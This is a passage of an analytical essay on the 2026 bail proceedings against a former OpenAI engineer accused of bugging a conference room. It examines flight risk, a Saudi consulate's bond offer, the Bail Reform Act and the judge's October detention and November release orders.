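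If the man who booked the flight is married to the passenger's sister, calling him only "a Saudi military official" is accurate but misleading. It suggests a government extracting a suspect's family rather than a relative helping a woman who has a baby and whose husband has just gone to jail. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* added the allegation that the seats were in business class, which makes the gift more expensive but doesn't show that it was official. His card statement, and any later repayment by the navy or an embassy, would largely settle whether it was.

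The cancelled ticket for October 11 is better evidence of help from the Saudi state, if prosecutors are right about who bought it. But governments sometimes help their citizens' stranded families get home, and prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing. She was free to leave and, by the defence's account, had to do so within two days. Helping her travel lawfully is very different from helping a man on bail evade a court, although an official willing to help her might be asked to help him too.

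Who paid for the tickets probably matters less to the bail decision than where Alfozan's wife and baby son were. Before October 10, to flee, he would have had to leave them behind or get them out too. Afterwards, he could join them by fleeing, and staying for trial meant living apart from them unless they came back.

### Money and a passport

The rest of the memo is mostly about his ability to flee. Prosecutors cited his $385,000 salary at OpenAI, a $2.2 million profit-sharing package and his earnings from earlier jobs at Meta and elsewhere, according to Bot Mutiny. They also cited at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia.

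The package is the largest of these figures and the least useful to a fugitive. If it vested evenly over four years, as is common at technology companies, he would have earned a little under a third of it, or about $690,000, after fifteen months at OpenAI, and would probably have lost the rest when the company fired him. His lawyers said that almost all of his wealth was the $1 million in his US investment account. If that is right, there cannot be much in the Saudi accounts. Bank records would show whether he kept a small balance there for visits, which would be unremarkable, or made a series of large transfers out of the US over the summer, which would be evidence that he intended to flee as well as that he had the means.

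Fleeing costs about as much as a plane ticket, which a man with a tenth of Alfozan's savings could afford. The obstacle would be traveling without a passport. Pernik had proposed that Alfozan surrender his and accept location monitoring, Goudsward and Soni reported. Airlines send passenger lists to the US government before international flights leave, so he would have trouble boarding one in San Francisco under his own name. American officials do not routinely check people who leave by land, and the Mexican border is less than a day's drive away, but he would need a travel document to fly on from there.

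Only a government can lawfully issue a replacement passport, so the claim of "considerable support" from a foreign government matters much more than the salary figures. The October evidence for that claim was thin. It consisted of the cancelled ticket, the royal's interest in hiring him, the disputed flight and an offer by the Saudi consulate to help with bail. Each of these could show that Saudi officials wanted him out of jail or working in Riyadh, but not that they would give a new passport to a man whom an American judge had ordered to stay.

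### What it means to have no extradition treaty

The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so if Alfozan reached Riyadh, the Saudi government would have no duty to send him back. It could return him as a courtesy, but it rarely if ever does that with its own citizens. Even a treaty might not have helped much, since many allow a country to refuse to extradite its own nationals.

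His case would then stop, because federal rules do not allow a trial to begin without the defendant, as the Supreme Court held in *Crosby v. United States* (1993). Prosecutors could keep the charge open indefinitely, because the time limits for bringing federal cases do not run while a person is a fugitive. They could add a charge of failing to appear, which in a case like this one carries up to five years on top of any sentence for the recording. They could also ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a request for his arrest.

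That last step would restrict his travel. He could live in Saudi Arabia and perhaps visit its Gulf neighbours, which also have no extradition treaties with the United States. He could not safely go to most of Europe. Changing planes in Istanbul, as his original itinerary required, would also be risky because Turkey does have a treaty. This would be a real loss for an engineer who wants to work on AI and invest in startups, but it is probably easier to bear than prison if he thinks he will be convicted.

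Two older cases, neither with any known connection to Alfozan, show how this works. In 2019 the Justice Department announced charges against two former Twitter employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo. It alleged that Saudi officials and an intermediary had persuaded them to use their staff access to look up private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. According to Brewminate's (2026) summary of the complaint, Alzabarah's managers confronted him in December 2015, and he resigned by email the next day while on his way to Saudi Arabia. He has never stood trial. Abouammo, who was living in Seattle, stood trial before a jury in San Francisco in 2022.

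Alzabarah left before anyone had charged him, so he had no bail conditions to break. A closer comparison is Abdulrahman Sameer Noorah, a Saudi student whom prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, charged with manslaughter in 2016 over a fatal hit-and-run. The Saudi consulate put up $100,000 to secure his release. He gave up his passport and wore an ankle monitor. In June 2017, about two weeks before his trial, he cut the monitor off and disappeared. A year later, Saudi officials confirmed that he was back in Saudi Arabia. American investigators suspected that he had left on a private plane with a false or replacement passport. In an intelligence bulletin declassified in January 2020, FBI analysts judged that Saudi officials "almost certainly" help citizens in the United States to flee legal trouble.

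Noorah had given up his passport and worn a monitor, the same two conditions that Pernik proposed. His escape shows that they can fail when somebody with resources helps the defendant. A judge cannot tell whether his escape was typical, because nobody has published a count of the Saudi defendants who got bail and came back to court.

The lack of an extradition treaty is also a fact about Saudi Arabia that would apply equally to any Saudi defendant, whatever the charge. If it were enough to justify detention, judges could jail nearly all Saudi defendants before trial. That is very close to the inference from nationality that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Motamedi*, where the defendant won even though the United States had no extradition treaty with Iran. The lack of a treaty makes flight permanent if it succeeds, so it adds force to whatever specific evidence there is that this defendant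 would try to flee.

### Whether danger can justify detention

In the memo, prosecutors argued that Alfozan was dangerous as well as likely to flee, and the danger made the headline of Combs (2026), *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'*. They also called the matter "a concern for the national security of the United States", Al-Monitor reported. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had hinted at the same concern in a statement the week before.

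There was something behind the phrase. Government officials had attended meetings in the conference room around the time that someone installed the recorder, according to Goudsward and Soni. Investigators said they had found parts for recording devices at Alfozan's home, and photographs on his phone of other OpenAI monitors and of a second conference room. Pernik replied that the parts were for home monitoring projects, one of which was an attempt to improve a smart litter box for the couple's cat. (Engineers do build such things. The explanation covers the parts, but not the photographs.)

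Even so, under *Twine* a finding of danger could not by itself keep Alfozan in jail on the present charge. Prosecutors could argue that because the Act's detention provision mentions the defendant's appearance and the safety of others in the same sentence, a judge who has properly opened a hearing over flight may then detain for danger. A few trial judges elsewhere have read it that way. But appeals courts in Boston, Philadelphia and New Orleans had rejected that reading before *Twine*, and a magistrate judge in San Francisco has to follow the Ninth Circuit.

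Even if Congress had put wiretapping on the list of serious case types, prosecutors would have had to show what he could do after his release, not just what he had allegedly done before. He had lost his job and his access to the building, and the FBI knew about both recorders. He could still pass on whatever he remembered or had stored somewhere. Jail would make that harder, as would supervised devices and a ban on contacting certain people, though less reliably.

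A judge may still consider danger when setting the terms of release, for example by forbidding a defendant to approach a former employer or restricting his use of computers. Danger may also affect the judge's decision about flight, which the Act does not provide for. The legal question about flight is how likely the defendant is to return, and the answer should be the same whether he is accused of taking government secrets or a colleague's property. But a judge who hears the words "national security" may, without noticing, require more certainty that the defendant will return before releasing him.

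### What prosecutors had not alleged by October 18

Prosecutors wrote, in a sentence that Goudsward and Soni quoted, that Alfozan had built the devices "all while communicating with individuals of significance in Saudi Arabia". "All while" means that the two things happened during the same period, not that one caused the other. Prosecutors did not allege in the October memo that the royal, or anybody else in the Saudi government, had asked Alfozan to record OpenAI's executives, or that anyone in Saudi Arabia knew about the recorder or received anything from it.

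The prosecutors acknowledged that they had not settled on a motive. In a passage that Al-Monitor quoted, they wrote that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve "his own business prospects", to help a foreign government "or both". This is correct as a statement about the charge. Pernik said there was no evidence that his client was spying for Saudi Arabia.

Alfozan's motive matters more to whether he would flee than to whether he is guilty. If Saudi officials had directed the recording, they would have a strong reason to get him out of the country before he could testify or make a deal with prosecutors, and they have the planes and passports to do it. If he acted alone, to impress a future employer or to learn something useful to a Saudi venture fund, they might see him as an embarrassment and leave his defense to his lawyers. The prosecutors' claim of foreign support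 is much more worrying in the first case, but in October they had not alleged that Saudi officials directed the recording.

Prosecutors made further allegations the next month. By November 24, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, had reported allegations that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files.

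## The October 19 hearing and the order to hold him

Alfozan had already appeared before a judge once when prosecutors filed their detention memo. Agents arrested him on a Friday, and the following Monday was a federal holiday, Columbus Day, so he first appeared in court on Tuesday, October 13. The court did not decide then whether to release him. He stayed in jail because the Bail Reform Act keeps a defendant in custody until the detention hearing. The hearing came four working days later, one day more than prosecutors can get without good cause, so the defence probably requested or agreed to some of the delay.

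Magistrate Judge Tse held the hearing on the morning of Monday, October 19. Two marshals brought Alfozan into court in an orange jumpsuit and a white face mask, according to *OpenAI bugging case comes to court* (Oreskovic, 2026). He did not speak during the hour-long hearing, Al-Monitor reported.

### What the defence offered

Pernik asked Tse to release Alfozan to home detention on the condition that he wear a GPS monitor and give up his travel documents, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026). Alfozan would also pledge about $1 million from a US investment account, which Pernik called "almost the entirety" of his assets. "Everything this man has he's willing to surrender," Pernik told the court, as Ortutay and Marcelo reported.

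Taken at face value, this was a serious offer. If Alfozan fled, he would forfeit four times the $250,000 maximum fine for the present charge and have almost nothing left.

Pernik also relied on Alfozan's ties to the US, where he had lived for 15 years, since he was about 20, and had a citizenship interview in November. Pernik told Tse that his client was an immigrant who wanted to stay, not a visitor or a tourist, according to ifeng's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The lawyers wrote in their motion that "Nationality is not evidence of flight", which is close to the Ninth Circuit's holding in *Motamedi*.

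Oreskovic also reported in the motion that 96 of the 138 airline bookings in Alfozan's email since January 2021, or 70 percent, were one-way. That overstates how often he set off without a return ticket, because a trip on two one-way tickets counts twice and a trip on a return ticket counts once. If he matched every one-way ticket out with another one back, the 96 bookings make 48 trips, compared with 42 on return tickets, so a little over half of his trips began with a one-way ticket. Even at that rate, the October booking is much weaker evidence. In the earlier worked example, the ticket would raise a 5 percent suspicion to about 8 percent, not 32.

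Pernik added that Alfozan's wife, who had left with their son nine days earlier, was willing to come back. This was potentially the most useful part of the offer, because if they returned, Alfozan would no longer have to flee to be with them. But the court had only his lawyer's word for it. Tse could have tested the promise by making her return a precondition of release, though the court had no power to keep her in the country once she arrived.

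### The consulate's offer to pay

In the same motion, Alfozan's lawyers said the Saudi consulate would cover any bond the court set and would refuse him new travel documents while he was on release. According to ifeng, this was the consulate in Los Angeles.

Reports differ on who would have put up the $1 million. Ortutay and Marcelo described it as Alfozan's own savings, while Oreskovic described a $1 million bond that the Saudi government had offered to guarantee. EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) included both accounts without reconciling them. Perhaps there was a single $1 million bond, secured by his savings and guaranteed by the consulate. The difference matters because Alfozan would lose his savings if he fled, but would lose nothing if the Saudi government paid the bond.

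His lawyers had some reason to mention the consulate. More money usually makes a bond look safer, and the promise about travel documents addressed the concern that Saudi officials might replace his passport. The lawyers may have expected each promise to make the other more convincing.

Tse returned to the consulate's document several times, ifeng reported. He asked whether the consulate would still pay if he set bail at $10 million, called the offer very problematic and compared it to a blank check. A judge who is unsure about a defendant can normally raise the bond until fleeing becomes too expensive, but that doesn't work if somebody else will pay whatever amount the judge sets.

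The consulate was also a poor surety. A defendant whose brother guarantees his bond knows that fleeing would ruin his brother, and the brother has a strong reason to watch him. The Saudi government would barely notice losing a million dollars, or even ten million. If the royal was as keen to recruit Alfozan as prosecutors alleged, some people close to that government might even have been glad if he fled to Saudi Arabia.

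The offer also did prosecutors a favour. Their other evidence of foreign support was thin, but the defence had now put forward a written undertaking from Saudi officials, with no upper limit. (It does not follow that those officials would help him escape. Paying a bond is lawful and public.)

If the consulate makes the same offer for most Saudis jailed in the United States, the document is weak evidence of any special interest in Alfozan. The consulate's record in other cases would settle this. A routine offer would still have been a poor guarantee, though, as Noorah's disappearance from Portland showed.

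The promise to withhold travel documents was a slightly stronger safeguard than the money, because breaking a written promise to a federal court would embarrass the Saudi government and make it harder for the next Saudi defendant to get bail. But a consulate in Los Angeles may not be able to bind officials in Riyadh, and no American court could punish them for issuing a passport. The promise would work only if the Saudi government wanted Alfozan to stand trial, which Tse doubted.

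### Why a larger bond would not have helped

Tse was worried about Alfozan's own money as well as the consulate's, and asked whether Saudi Arabia would reimburse Alfozan if he fled and forfeited it. According to Oreskovic, Tse suggested that even $1 million might not keep a man who "potentially has access to much greater wealth" from fleeing.

If an outsider would repay a share r of a defendant's bond B, fleeing costs the defendant B(1 − r).

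| Share repaid (r) | Cost of fleeing on a $1 million bond | Cost of fleeing on a $10 million bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Half | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Nine-tenths | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All | $0 | $0 |

If the outsider will repay only part of the loss, the judge can make up for it by setting a larger bond. For fleeing to cost the defendant $1 million, the bond must be $10 million if the outsider will repay 90 percent, and $100 million if the outsider will repay 99 percent. If the outsider will repay the full loss (r = 1), no bond is large enough.

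In practice the limit comes sooner, because Alfozan had about $1 million that an American court could take. On a $10 million bond, he would owe the other $9 million as a debt, but nobody could collect it from him in Riyadh. So the second column of the table applies only if he or someone he cared about had $10 million to lose.

The formula is only as reliable as the guess at r, and nobody had shown that r was close to 1. An offer to pay a man's bond to get him out of jail doesn't promise to reimburse him if he runs. The formula should also use the defendant's own estimate of r, not the judge's. Alfozan would have to give up nearly everything he owned and trust Saudi officials to repay him without an enforceable contract. Once he was in Riyadh, they would have little need to do so.

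On the other hand, a generous salary at the royal's AI venture would repay him without looking like repayment, and over a few years it could exceed what he had lost. Tse was right to treat the $1 million as worth less than its face value, but it was still worth something, especially to a man who may not have known what anybody in Riyadh would do for him.

The formula also includes only money. Even with full repayment, Alfozan would lose his green card and his California home, and would risk arrest in any country willing to send him back.

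### What the law says about the source of bail money

Even before the Bail Reform Act, judges were asking where bail money came from. In *United States v. Nebbia* (1966), the federal appeals court in New York held that a judge did not have to release a defendant merely because someone had deposited the full amount in cash. The judge could first find out who had put up the money and whether losing it would matter to the defendant.

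Congress wrote a version of that rule into section 3142(g), under which the judge "shall decline" property that, "because of its source, will not reasonably assure the appearance" of the defendant. So Tse had to refuse Saudi government money if he concluded that it would give Alfozan no reason to come back.

The rule doesn't quite fit the consulate's offer, because it covers property and the consulate had made a promise. But a judge must also be satisfied that a surety can and will pay, and it is hard to collect a debt from a foreign government because its property is largely immune from seizure in American courts. A cash deposit would have solved the collection problem, but not the original problem that the money didn't belong to Alfozan.

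As far as anyone has reported, Alfozan's own savings came from a decade of work at American technology companies, a legitimate source. The rule in section 3142(g) concerns where money comes from before release, not who might replace it afterwards. Tse could still consider the chance that someone would repay Alfozan when deciding whether the conditions as a whole were sufficient, but the rule on sources gave him no ground to refuse the savings themselves.

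### The finding of a "significant" risk

Tse ruled that there was a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear, and ordered him held without bail. Tse said the case was a bigger one because "once he leaves, there's no getting him back." The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for November 6, when a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence for the case to go on. That hearing normally has to take place within fourteen days of the first appearance if the defendant is in custody, so Alfozan had presumably agreed to a later date.

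A significant risk does not quite meet the Act's standard for detention, since a monitor and a large bond can sometimes reduce such a risk to a level a court can accept. Judges often speak loosely from the bench, and the Act requires them to put their reasons for detention in writing, so one adjective should not be given too much weight. Still, "significant" describes only the size of the risk and leaves open whether the proposed conditions would reduce it enough.

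Tse's remark about not getting Alfozan back was accurate, but it would apply equally to any Saudi defendant, so under *Motamedi* the remark alone would have been a weak basis for the order.

Alfozan's contacts with the royal, his family's departure and the consulate's offer were all evidence about him in particular, though the offer may have shown only what Saudi officials were prepared to do for him. Together they made the risk of flight considerably higher than it would be for an ordinary green card holder with a clean record and a good job history. The "much greater wealth" deserves little weight because Tse called it only potential. Tse had good reason to doubt the bond, but in the remarks that reporters quoted, he said less about why home detention, a monitor and a surrendered passport would fail.

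### Was the citizenship interview a reason to stay?

Pernik told the court that Alfozan was "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream". That was optimistic even before the arrest, because an applicant who passes the interview still needs formal approval and then has to take an oath, sometimes the same day and sometimes months later.

After the arrest, the timetable mattered little, because immigration officials would probably delay the decision or refuse the application while the charge was pending. Applicants must also show "good moral character", so a conviction would make approval much harder, and impossible while he was on probation.

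So by October 19 citizenship was a prize that Alfozan could collect only if he beat the charge. It therefore gave him the strongest reason to stay if he expected to win, in which case he had little reason to run anyway. If he expected a conviction, the interview was worth almost nothing to him. Tse could not know which of these Alfozan expected. The interview did show that he had been building a life in the US shortly before his arrest, but it was weak evidence of what he would do next. (Once Tse had ordered him held, he was also likely to miss it.)

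His fifteen years in the country are a stronger argument for releasing him. An arrest doesn't end friendships, and someone who has spent his whole adult life in one place loses a lot by leaving for good. But his client's wife, son and at least one prospective employer now all gave him reasons to leave, which made the argument harder for Pernik to make.

### Refusing the money and releasing him anyway

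Tse could have turned down the consulate's money and still released Alfozan, because he did not have to accept or reject the defence's package as a whole. He could have kept the home detention, the monitor, the surrendered passport and the $1 million in savings, and held the consulate to its promise about travel documents.

One could reasonably argue that this would not have worked. Even if the money was refused, Tse would still have known that the consulate had offered it, and if Saudi officials were willing to pay any sum to get Alfozan out of jail, they might also be willing to help him once he was out. On that view, the offer weakened the whole package, not just the bond.

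But the argument goes too far if a judge applies it strictly, because it would allow a foreign government to keep one of its own citizens in an American jail simply by offering to help him, whether or not he had asked for the help or wanted it. It also treats a government's willingness to pay a lawful bond as a sign that it would smuggle the defendant out of the country, which is a very different act. Noorah's case shows that smuggling can follow payment of a bond, but not that it usually does.

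The October package lacked a guarantor whom Alfozan would be ashamed to ruin. Dozens of friends had written in support of him, but news accounts of the hearing do not mention any of them offering to guarantee the bond. A friend with a house and a salary in California is a much better surety than a state, even for a smaller sum, because the friend would feel the loss and Alfozan would know it. Saudi officials could repay a friend too, but the friend would have to be willing to take the money and to explain it if the FBI asked.

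On the October evidence, Tse had good grounds to refuse the consulate's money but weaker grounds to refuse release. The order was defensible because the family had just left and the defence had offered no surety with a personal stake, though a better proposal could change it. In November, Tse accepted a bond that combined $500,000 from Alfozan with guarantees from three long-term friends, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

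## The November order releasing him on a $1 million bond

On November 24, thirty-six days after ordering Alfozan held, Tse agreed to let him wait for trial at home. Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, had asked Tse to reconsider.

### How a detained defendant gets a second hearing

Rizk could have taken the October order straight to a district judge, who would have considered it afresh without requiring anything new. He went back to Tse instead, which left him free to go to a district judge if Tse refused. Going to the district judge first would have been awkward if he lost, because a magistrate judge is unlikely to free someone whom a district judge has just decided to hold.

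Under section 3142(f), the same judge can reopen a hearing only after finding that there is information "not known to the movant at the time of the hearing" (the movant is the side asking to reopen it). The information must also have "a material bearing" on whether any conditions of release would be enough.

Defendants often come back to court with information they already had. In *United States v. Hare* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused to count testimony from a defendant's relatives and a friend as new because he could have called them at the first hearing. Under that reading, a guarantee from Alfozan's old friends was not new information in November, since he had known them for years and dozens of friends had already written to the court for him. In practice, many magistrate judges are less strict and will consider an improved bail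 package, but Rizk was safer relying on a fact that had not existed in October.

A case from the same federal district provides a very clear example of a material change. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson had kept Alejandro Toledo, a former president of Peru, in jail as a flight risk while Peru sought his extradition on corruption charges. In March 2020 Hixson released Toledo, then 74, because the coronavirus pandemic had made jail dangerous for a man of that age. The order is not a precedent on section 3142(f), because extradition cases fall outside the Bail Reform Act and have a stricter test for bail. Rizk had no change as dramatic as the pandemic and relied on what prosecutors said they had failed to find.

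### A formal charge and a trial date

By then the case had moved from a complaint to a formal charge. On November 6, Alfozan pleaded not guilty before a magistrate judge to one count of intercepting oral communications, according to ifeng, citing the Wall Street Journal. The court had scheduled a preliminary hearing for that day, but a formal charge makes such a hearing unnecessary.

To try a felony charged by complaint, prosecutors need a grand jury indictment or, if the defendant gives up his right to one, an information, which prosecutors sign themselves. Reporters have not said which Alfozan faced or when prosecutors filed it. They very probably filed it between the October 19 hearing and the November 6 plea, because the Speedy Trial Act normally gives prosecutors thirty days from the arrest, which in this case ended on November 8.

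In October, prosecutors warned of "additional serious charges". Later that month, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026), investigators were assessing whether Alfozan had planned to share OpenAI's information with Saudi officials, which could have led to an economic espionage charge. A grand jury needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than a trial jury's, yet prosecutors went ahead with the recording charge alone. They can add charges later, so they may have been waiting for more evidence. But by November a heavier sentence seemed somewhat less likely than it had in October, which gave Alfozan somewhat less reason to flee.

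On November 17, District Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for January 20, 2027, after the defence asked for a speedy trial (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors had until November 24 to hand over FBI reports. They were also contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

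The early trial date helped the case for release because Alfozan would be on bail for only eight weeks. It did less to reduce the risk of flight near the end of that period, when a defendant who expects to lose has the most reason to flee. Noorah disappeared about two weeks before his own trial. Alfozan's request for a speedy trial is weak evidence that he meant to attend it, since nearly anyone in jail would want an early date. If he still wants that date now that he is at home, that will be stronger evidence.

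### Rizk's motion

Rizk filed his motion in the week before the hearing. He wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, and none to support "speculation" that he was working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny, which took the quotations from CNBC.

The absence of new evidence can count as new information because nobody could know in October what a search of Alfozan's devices and accounts would produce. By mid-November, investigators had been looking for more than five weeks without finding new evidence, which Alfozan's lawyers could not have told Tse on October 19.

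How much the lack of proof should have changed Tse's view depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in October there was a 30 percent chance that Alfozan was acting for Saudi officials, and that if he was, the FBI had a 50 percent chance of finding proof by mid-November. Finding none would lower the 30 percent to about 18 percent. If the FBI instead had a 90 percent chance of finding proof, finding none would lower it to about 4 percent. If files were encrypted, or agents had not yet managed to open a phone, the result would be closer to 18 percent than to 4 percent.

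The admission was also limited to new evidence. Prosecutors already had the messages with the royal, the Riyadh plans and the cancelled ticket before November, and they withdrew none of it. That evidence had always been stronger proof that Alfozan had somewhere to go than that he was spying.

### The recordings on his computer

Prosecutors said, however, that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of sound recordings. Dozens of them, made throughout September 2026, captured people talking at OpenAI, and many of those involved "what may be trade secrets", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026).

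This seems to conflict with the admission in Rizk's motion, but both can be true. A person can possess a recording that contains a trade secret without having stolen the secret. For ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. A folder of recordings is evidence of what he had, but much weaker evidence of whom it was for.

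OpenAI estimates that the recorder was behind the television for only about two days. The recordings were made throughout September, so most of them must have come from another device, perhaps the second recorder, a phone or a laptop.

If these were his own team's meetings and Alfozan attended them, the exception for participants could mean that making many of the files was not a federal crime, although California law usually requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. If they were executives' meetings that he did not attend, each could support a further count, and the case against him would be far stronger than it was in October.

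A stronger case against Alfozan gives him more reason to flee, and the evidence against him had grown stronger between the two hearings. Under *Motamedi*, though, the strength of the evidence carries limited weight at a bail hearing.

### The government's reply

Prosecutors opposed release and said that Alfozan was still a flight risk because of his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". They had used the same words in October, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The argument still applied, since Rizk's motion did not change Alfozan's resources or ties. But Tse had accepted it when it came with the suggestion that worse charges might follow, and in November prosecutors had to rely more on the argument alone.

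They also wrote that the motion "blithely dismisses the seriousness" of the charge and seemed to rest on an unsupported assumption that the government had finished investigating. The complaint about seriousness is fairly weak, because Congress left the charge off the Act's list of serious case types.

The point about the investigation is correct as a reply to Rizk, since evidence could turn up in December. But it is a flawed reason to keep a man in jail, because an investigation can go on for years and the same argument would apply just as well next summer. The Act also requires the judge to consider the offence charged, not one that prosecutors might charge later. Prosecutors could fairly ask Tse to consider the chance of heavier charges when judging the temptation to flee, but he had to give that chance less weight because of all the evidence they had not found.

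### What Tse ordered

Tse ruled for Alfozan after a hearing on Tuesday, November 24. He said that the government's case, which was limited to intercepting oral communications, did not justify keeping him in jail, according to Deccan Chronicle, which carried an AFP summary of the New York Times' report. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and "The government doesn't have that."

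Alfozan was to pay $500,000 of the $1 million bond, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest. He would await trial at his home in Millbrae, just south of San Francisco, and had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, according to ifeng's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), another article relaying CNBC's reporting.

News accounts of the order do not mention his passport. He very likely gave it up, since he offered in October to hand over his travel documents and federal judges routinely require this of defendants who might flee abroad. The accounts also do not mention limits on internet use or on contact with Saudi officials. An internet ban would do little to stop him from leaving, but a ban on contacting officials would be useful, because without a passport he would probably need help from one of them.

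Rizk expected Alfozan to leave the Santa Clara County jail on the morning of Wednesday, November 25. KQED reported on December 3 that he was out on the bond. If he left on schedule, he had spent 47 days in custody. If Tse had refused to release him, he would have spent 103 days in custody by the first day of the trial.

### The two packages compared

| Item | October offer, refused | November order |
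|---|---|---|
| Alfozan's own money | About $1 million from an investment account | $500,000 |
| Other guarantors | The Saudi consulate, for any sum | Three longtime friends, for $500,000 in total |
| Monitoring | GPS monitor | Ankle monitor |
| Where he must stay | Home detention | Home in Millbrae, and no travel outside Northern California |
| Travel documents | He would surrender them, and the consulate promised not to replace them | Surrender likely, though not reported |
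| His wife and son | Abroad, with his wife willing to return | Not reported |
| Formal charge | None yet, only the complaint | One count, with a plea of not guilty |
| Trial date | None | January 20, 2027 |
| Evidence of work for Saudi Arabia | Under investigation | Nothing new found, by the defence's account |

The restrictions on his movements are roughly the same in both columns. They may be a little looser in November, depending on whether Tse confined him to the house or only required him to live there.

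Alfozan also put up less of his own money, and by that measure alone, the package Tse accepted was weaker than the one he had refused. Pernik had offered almost everything his client owned, and Tse released Alfozan for about half of it. If the other half was still in the account, Alfozan could use it to start again in Riyadh, although six weeks of legal fees in a federal case may have taken a good part of it.

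### Which change mattered

Dropping the consulate's money removed the part of the October offer that had bothered Tse most. But he could have refused that money in October and still released Alfozan, so its removal alone cannot explain the November order.

The friends' guarantee was a real improvement. If they split it equally, each stood to lose about $167,000, a painful amount for most people, even Bay Area engineers. Courts often make sureties jointly liable, so one friend could owe the whole $500,000 if the other two were unable to pay. Under the federal rules, a judge must declare a bond forfeited when the defendant breaks one of its conditions. The judge can later grant relief, for instance to a surety who brings the defendant back, but the friends would have little chance of bringing Alfozan back from Riyadh. He would know all this before he cut off a monitor, and the friends would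 have good reason to keep an eye on him and call his lawyer if he stopped answering.

Yet the remarks that reporters quoted were about the evidence. Tse talked about the absence of a spy story and the narrow charge, and ifeng reported that he found no "imminent" risk of flight. The Act requires written reasons for detaining someone but not for releasing them, so these few sentences in the press may be the best guide to what persuaded him, and they suggest that the state of the evidence mattered most.

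Those remarks leave out a step that the law requires between spying and flight risk. Not being a spy would not by itself entitle Alfozan to release, since a man who bugged a conference room purely for his own career could still get on a plane. The spy theory matters because it would give Saudi officials a reason to rescue him and cover his losses. As that theory weakens, they become less likely to replace his passport or reimburse the bond, which makes the bond more effective. Three friends' savings might not have kept him from fleeing if he had an active Saudi operation behind him, but they probably would have without one.

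Tse's November order was less of a reversal than the two headlines suggest. Prosecutors had not alleged in October that anyone in Saudi Arabia directed the recording, and they still had not in November, after more time to investigate. A stricter judge could reasonably have found this too small a change to justify release, since Alfozan's family had left and the royal was as interested in hiring him as before. But the government still had the burden of proof, and it now had to show that a package with better guarantors would fail. Releasing him was the better decision given what Tse had in November, I think mainly because of the friends, whatever weight Tse gave them.

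### Could Saudi Arabia repay the friends?

In October, Tse raised a doubt about Alfozan's own savings that also applies to the friends. The Saudi government had offered to cover any bond and could easily afford another $500,000. KQED quoted Tse as calling the offer "possibly limitless".

In the published accounts of the November hearing, the judge does not return to this point. He may have dealt with it when he approved the friends, since judges usually question people who offer to act as sureties. He could have asked them under oath, when a false answer would be a crime, whether anyone had promised to reimburse them.

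Repayment would weaken the guarantee only if Alfozan believed, before he left, that the money would reach his friends. Either it would have to be arranged in advance, which at least one of them might report, or he would have to trust officials in Riyadh to repay three people in California once they had him back. The friends would also have to be willing to take the money. These conditions make full repayment less likely for them than it was for Alfozan, who could have received his as a salary. If Tse did not ask about repayment, he left a risk unexamined, but a smaller one than the consulate's blank check had created in October.

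## The government's attempt to return him to custody

Prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release on November 25, the day after Tse granted it and the day he was due to leave jail. According to KQED, the motion relied on their October argument. They wrote that his links to Saudi Arabia "create an incentive for him to abandon" the United States. They also called him "disincentivized to stay in the United States to see this case through", wording very close to their October memo's, and said this was as true now as when Tse first detained him.

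### The claim that he had as little reason to stay as before

This claim could help prosecutors. Section 3142(f) requires new information to reopen the hearing, so if nothing relevant had changed since October, Tse arguably had no power to do so. News accounts do not report whether prosecutors made this argument.

The claim could also mean that Alfozan was as tempted to leave as he had been in October. This is harder to assess because some changes since then gave him more reason to leave and others gave him less. The evidence against him had grown, and he had been apart from his wife and son for more than six weeks. But prosecutors had not filed the heavier charges they had warned of, and three friends would now lose $500,000 if he ran.

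Even if it does, Alfozan would not automatically be detained as he was in October. Tse also based that decision on the Saudi government's open-ended offer to pay his bail and its purchase of one-way tickets for his wife and child, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The consulate's money is no longer part of the bail package, and the defence says a brother-in-law paid for the family's flight.

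Prosecutors again cited the royal's messages and described other Saudi contacts. Focal News reported that Alfozan had also used WhatsApp to communicate with representatives of the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. A partner in a Saudi venture capital firm would have ordinary reasons to know people there. The contacts add to the evidence that he could find work in Riyadh, but they do little to show that he could get there, because the interior ministry issues Saudi passports.

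### What prosecutors say he recorded

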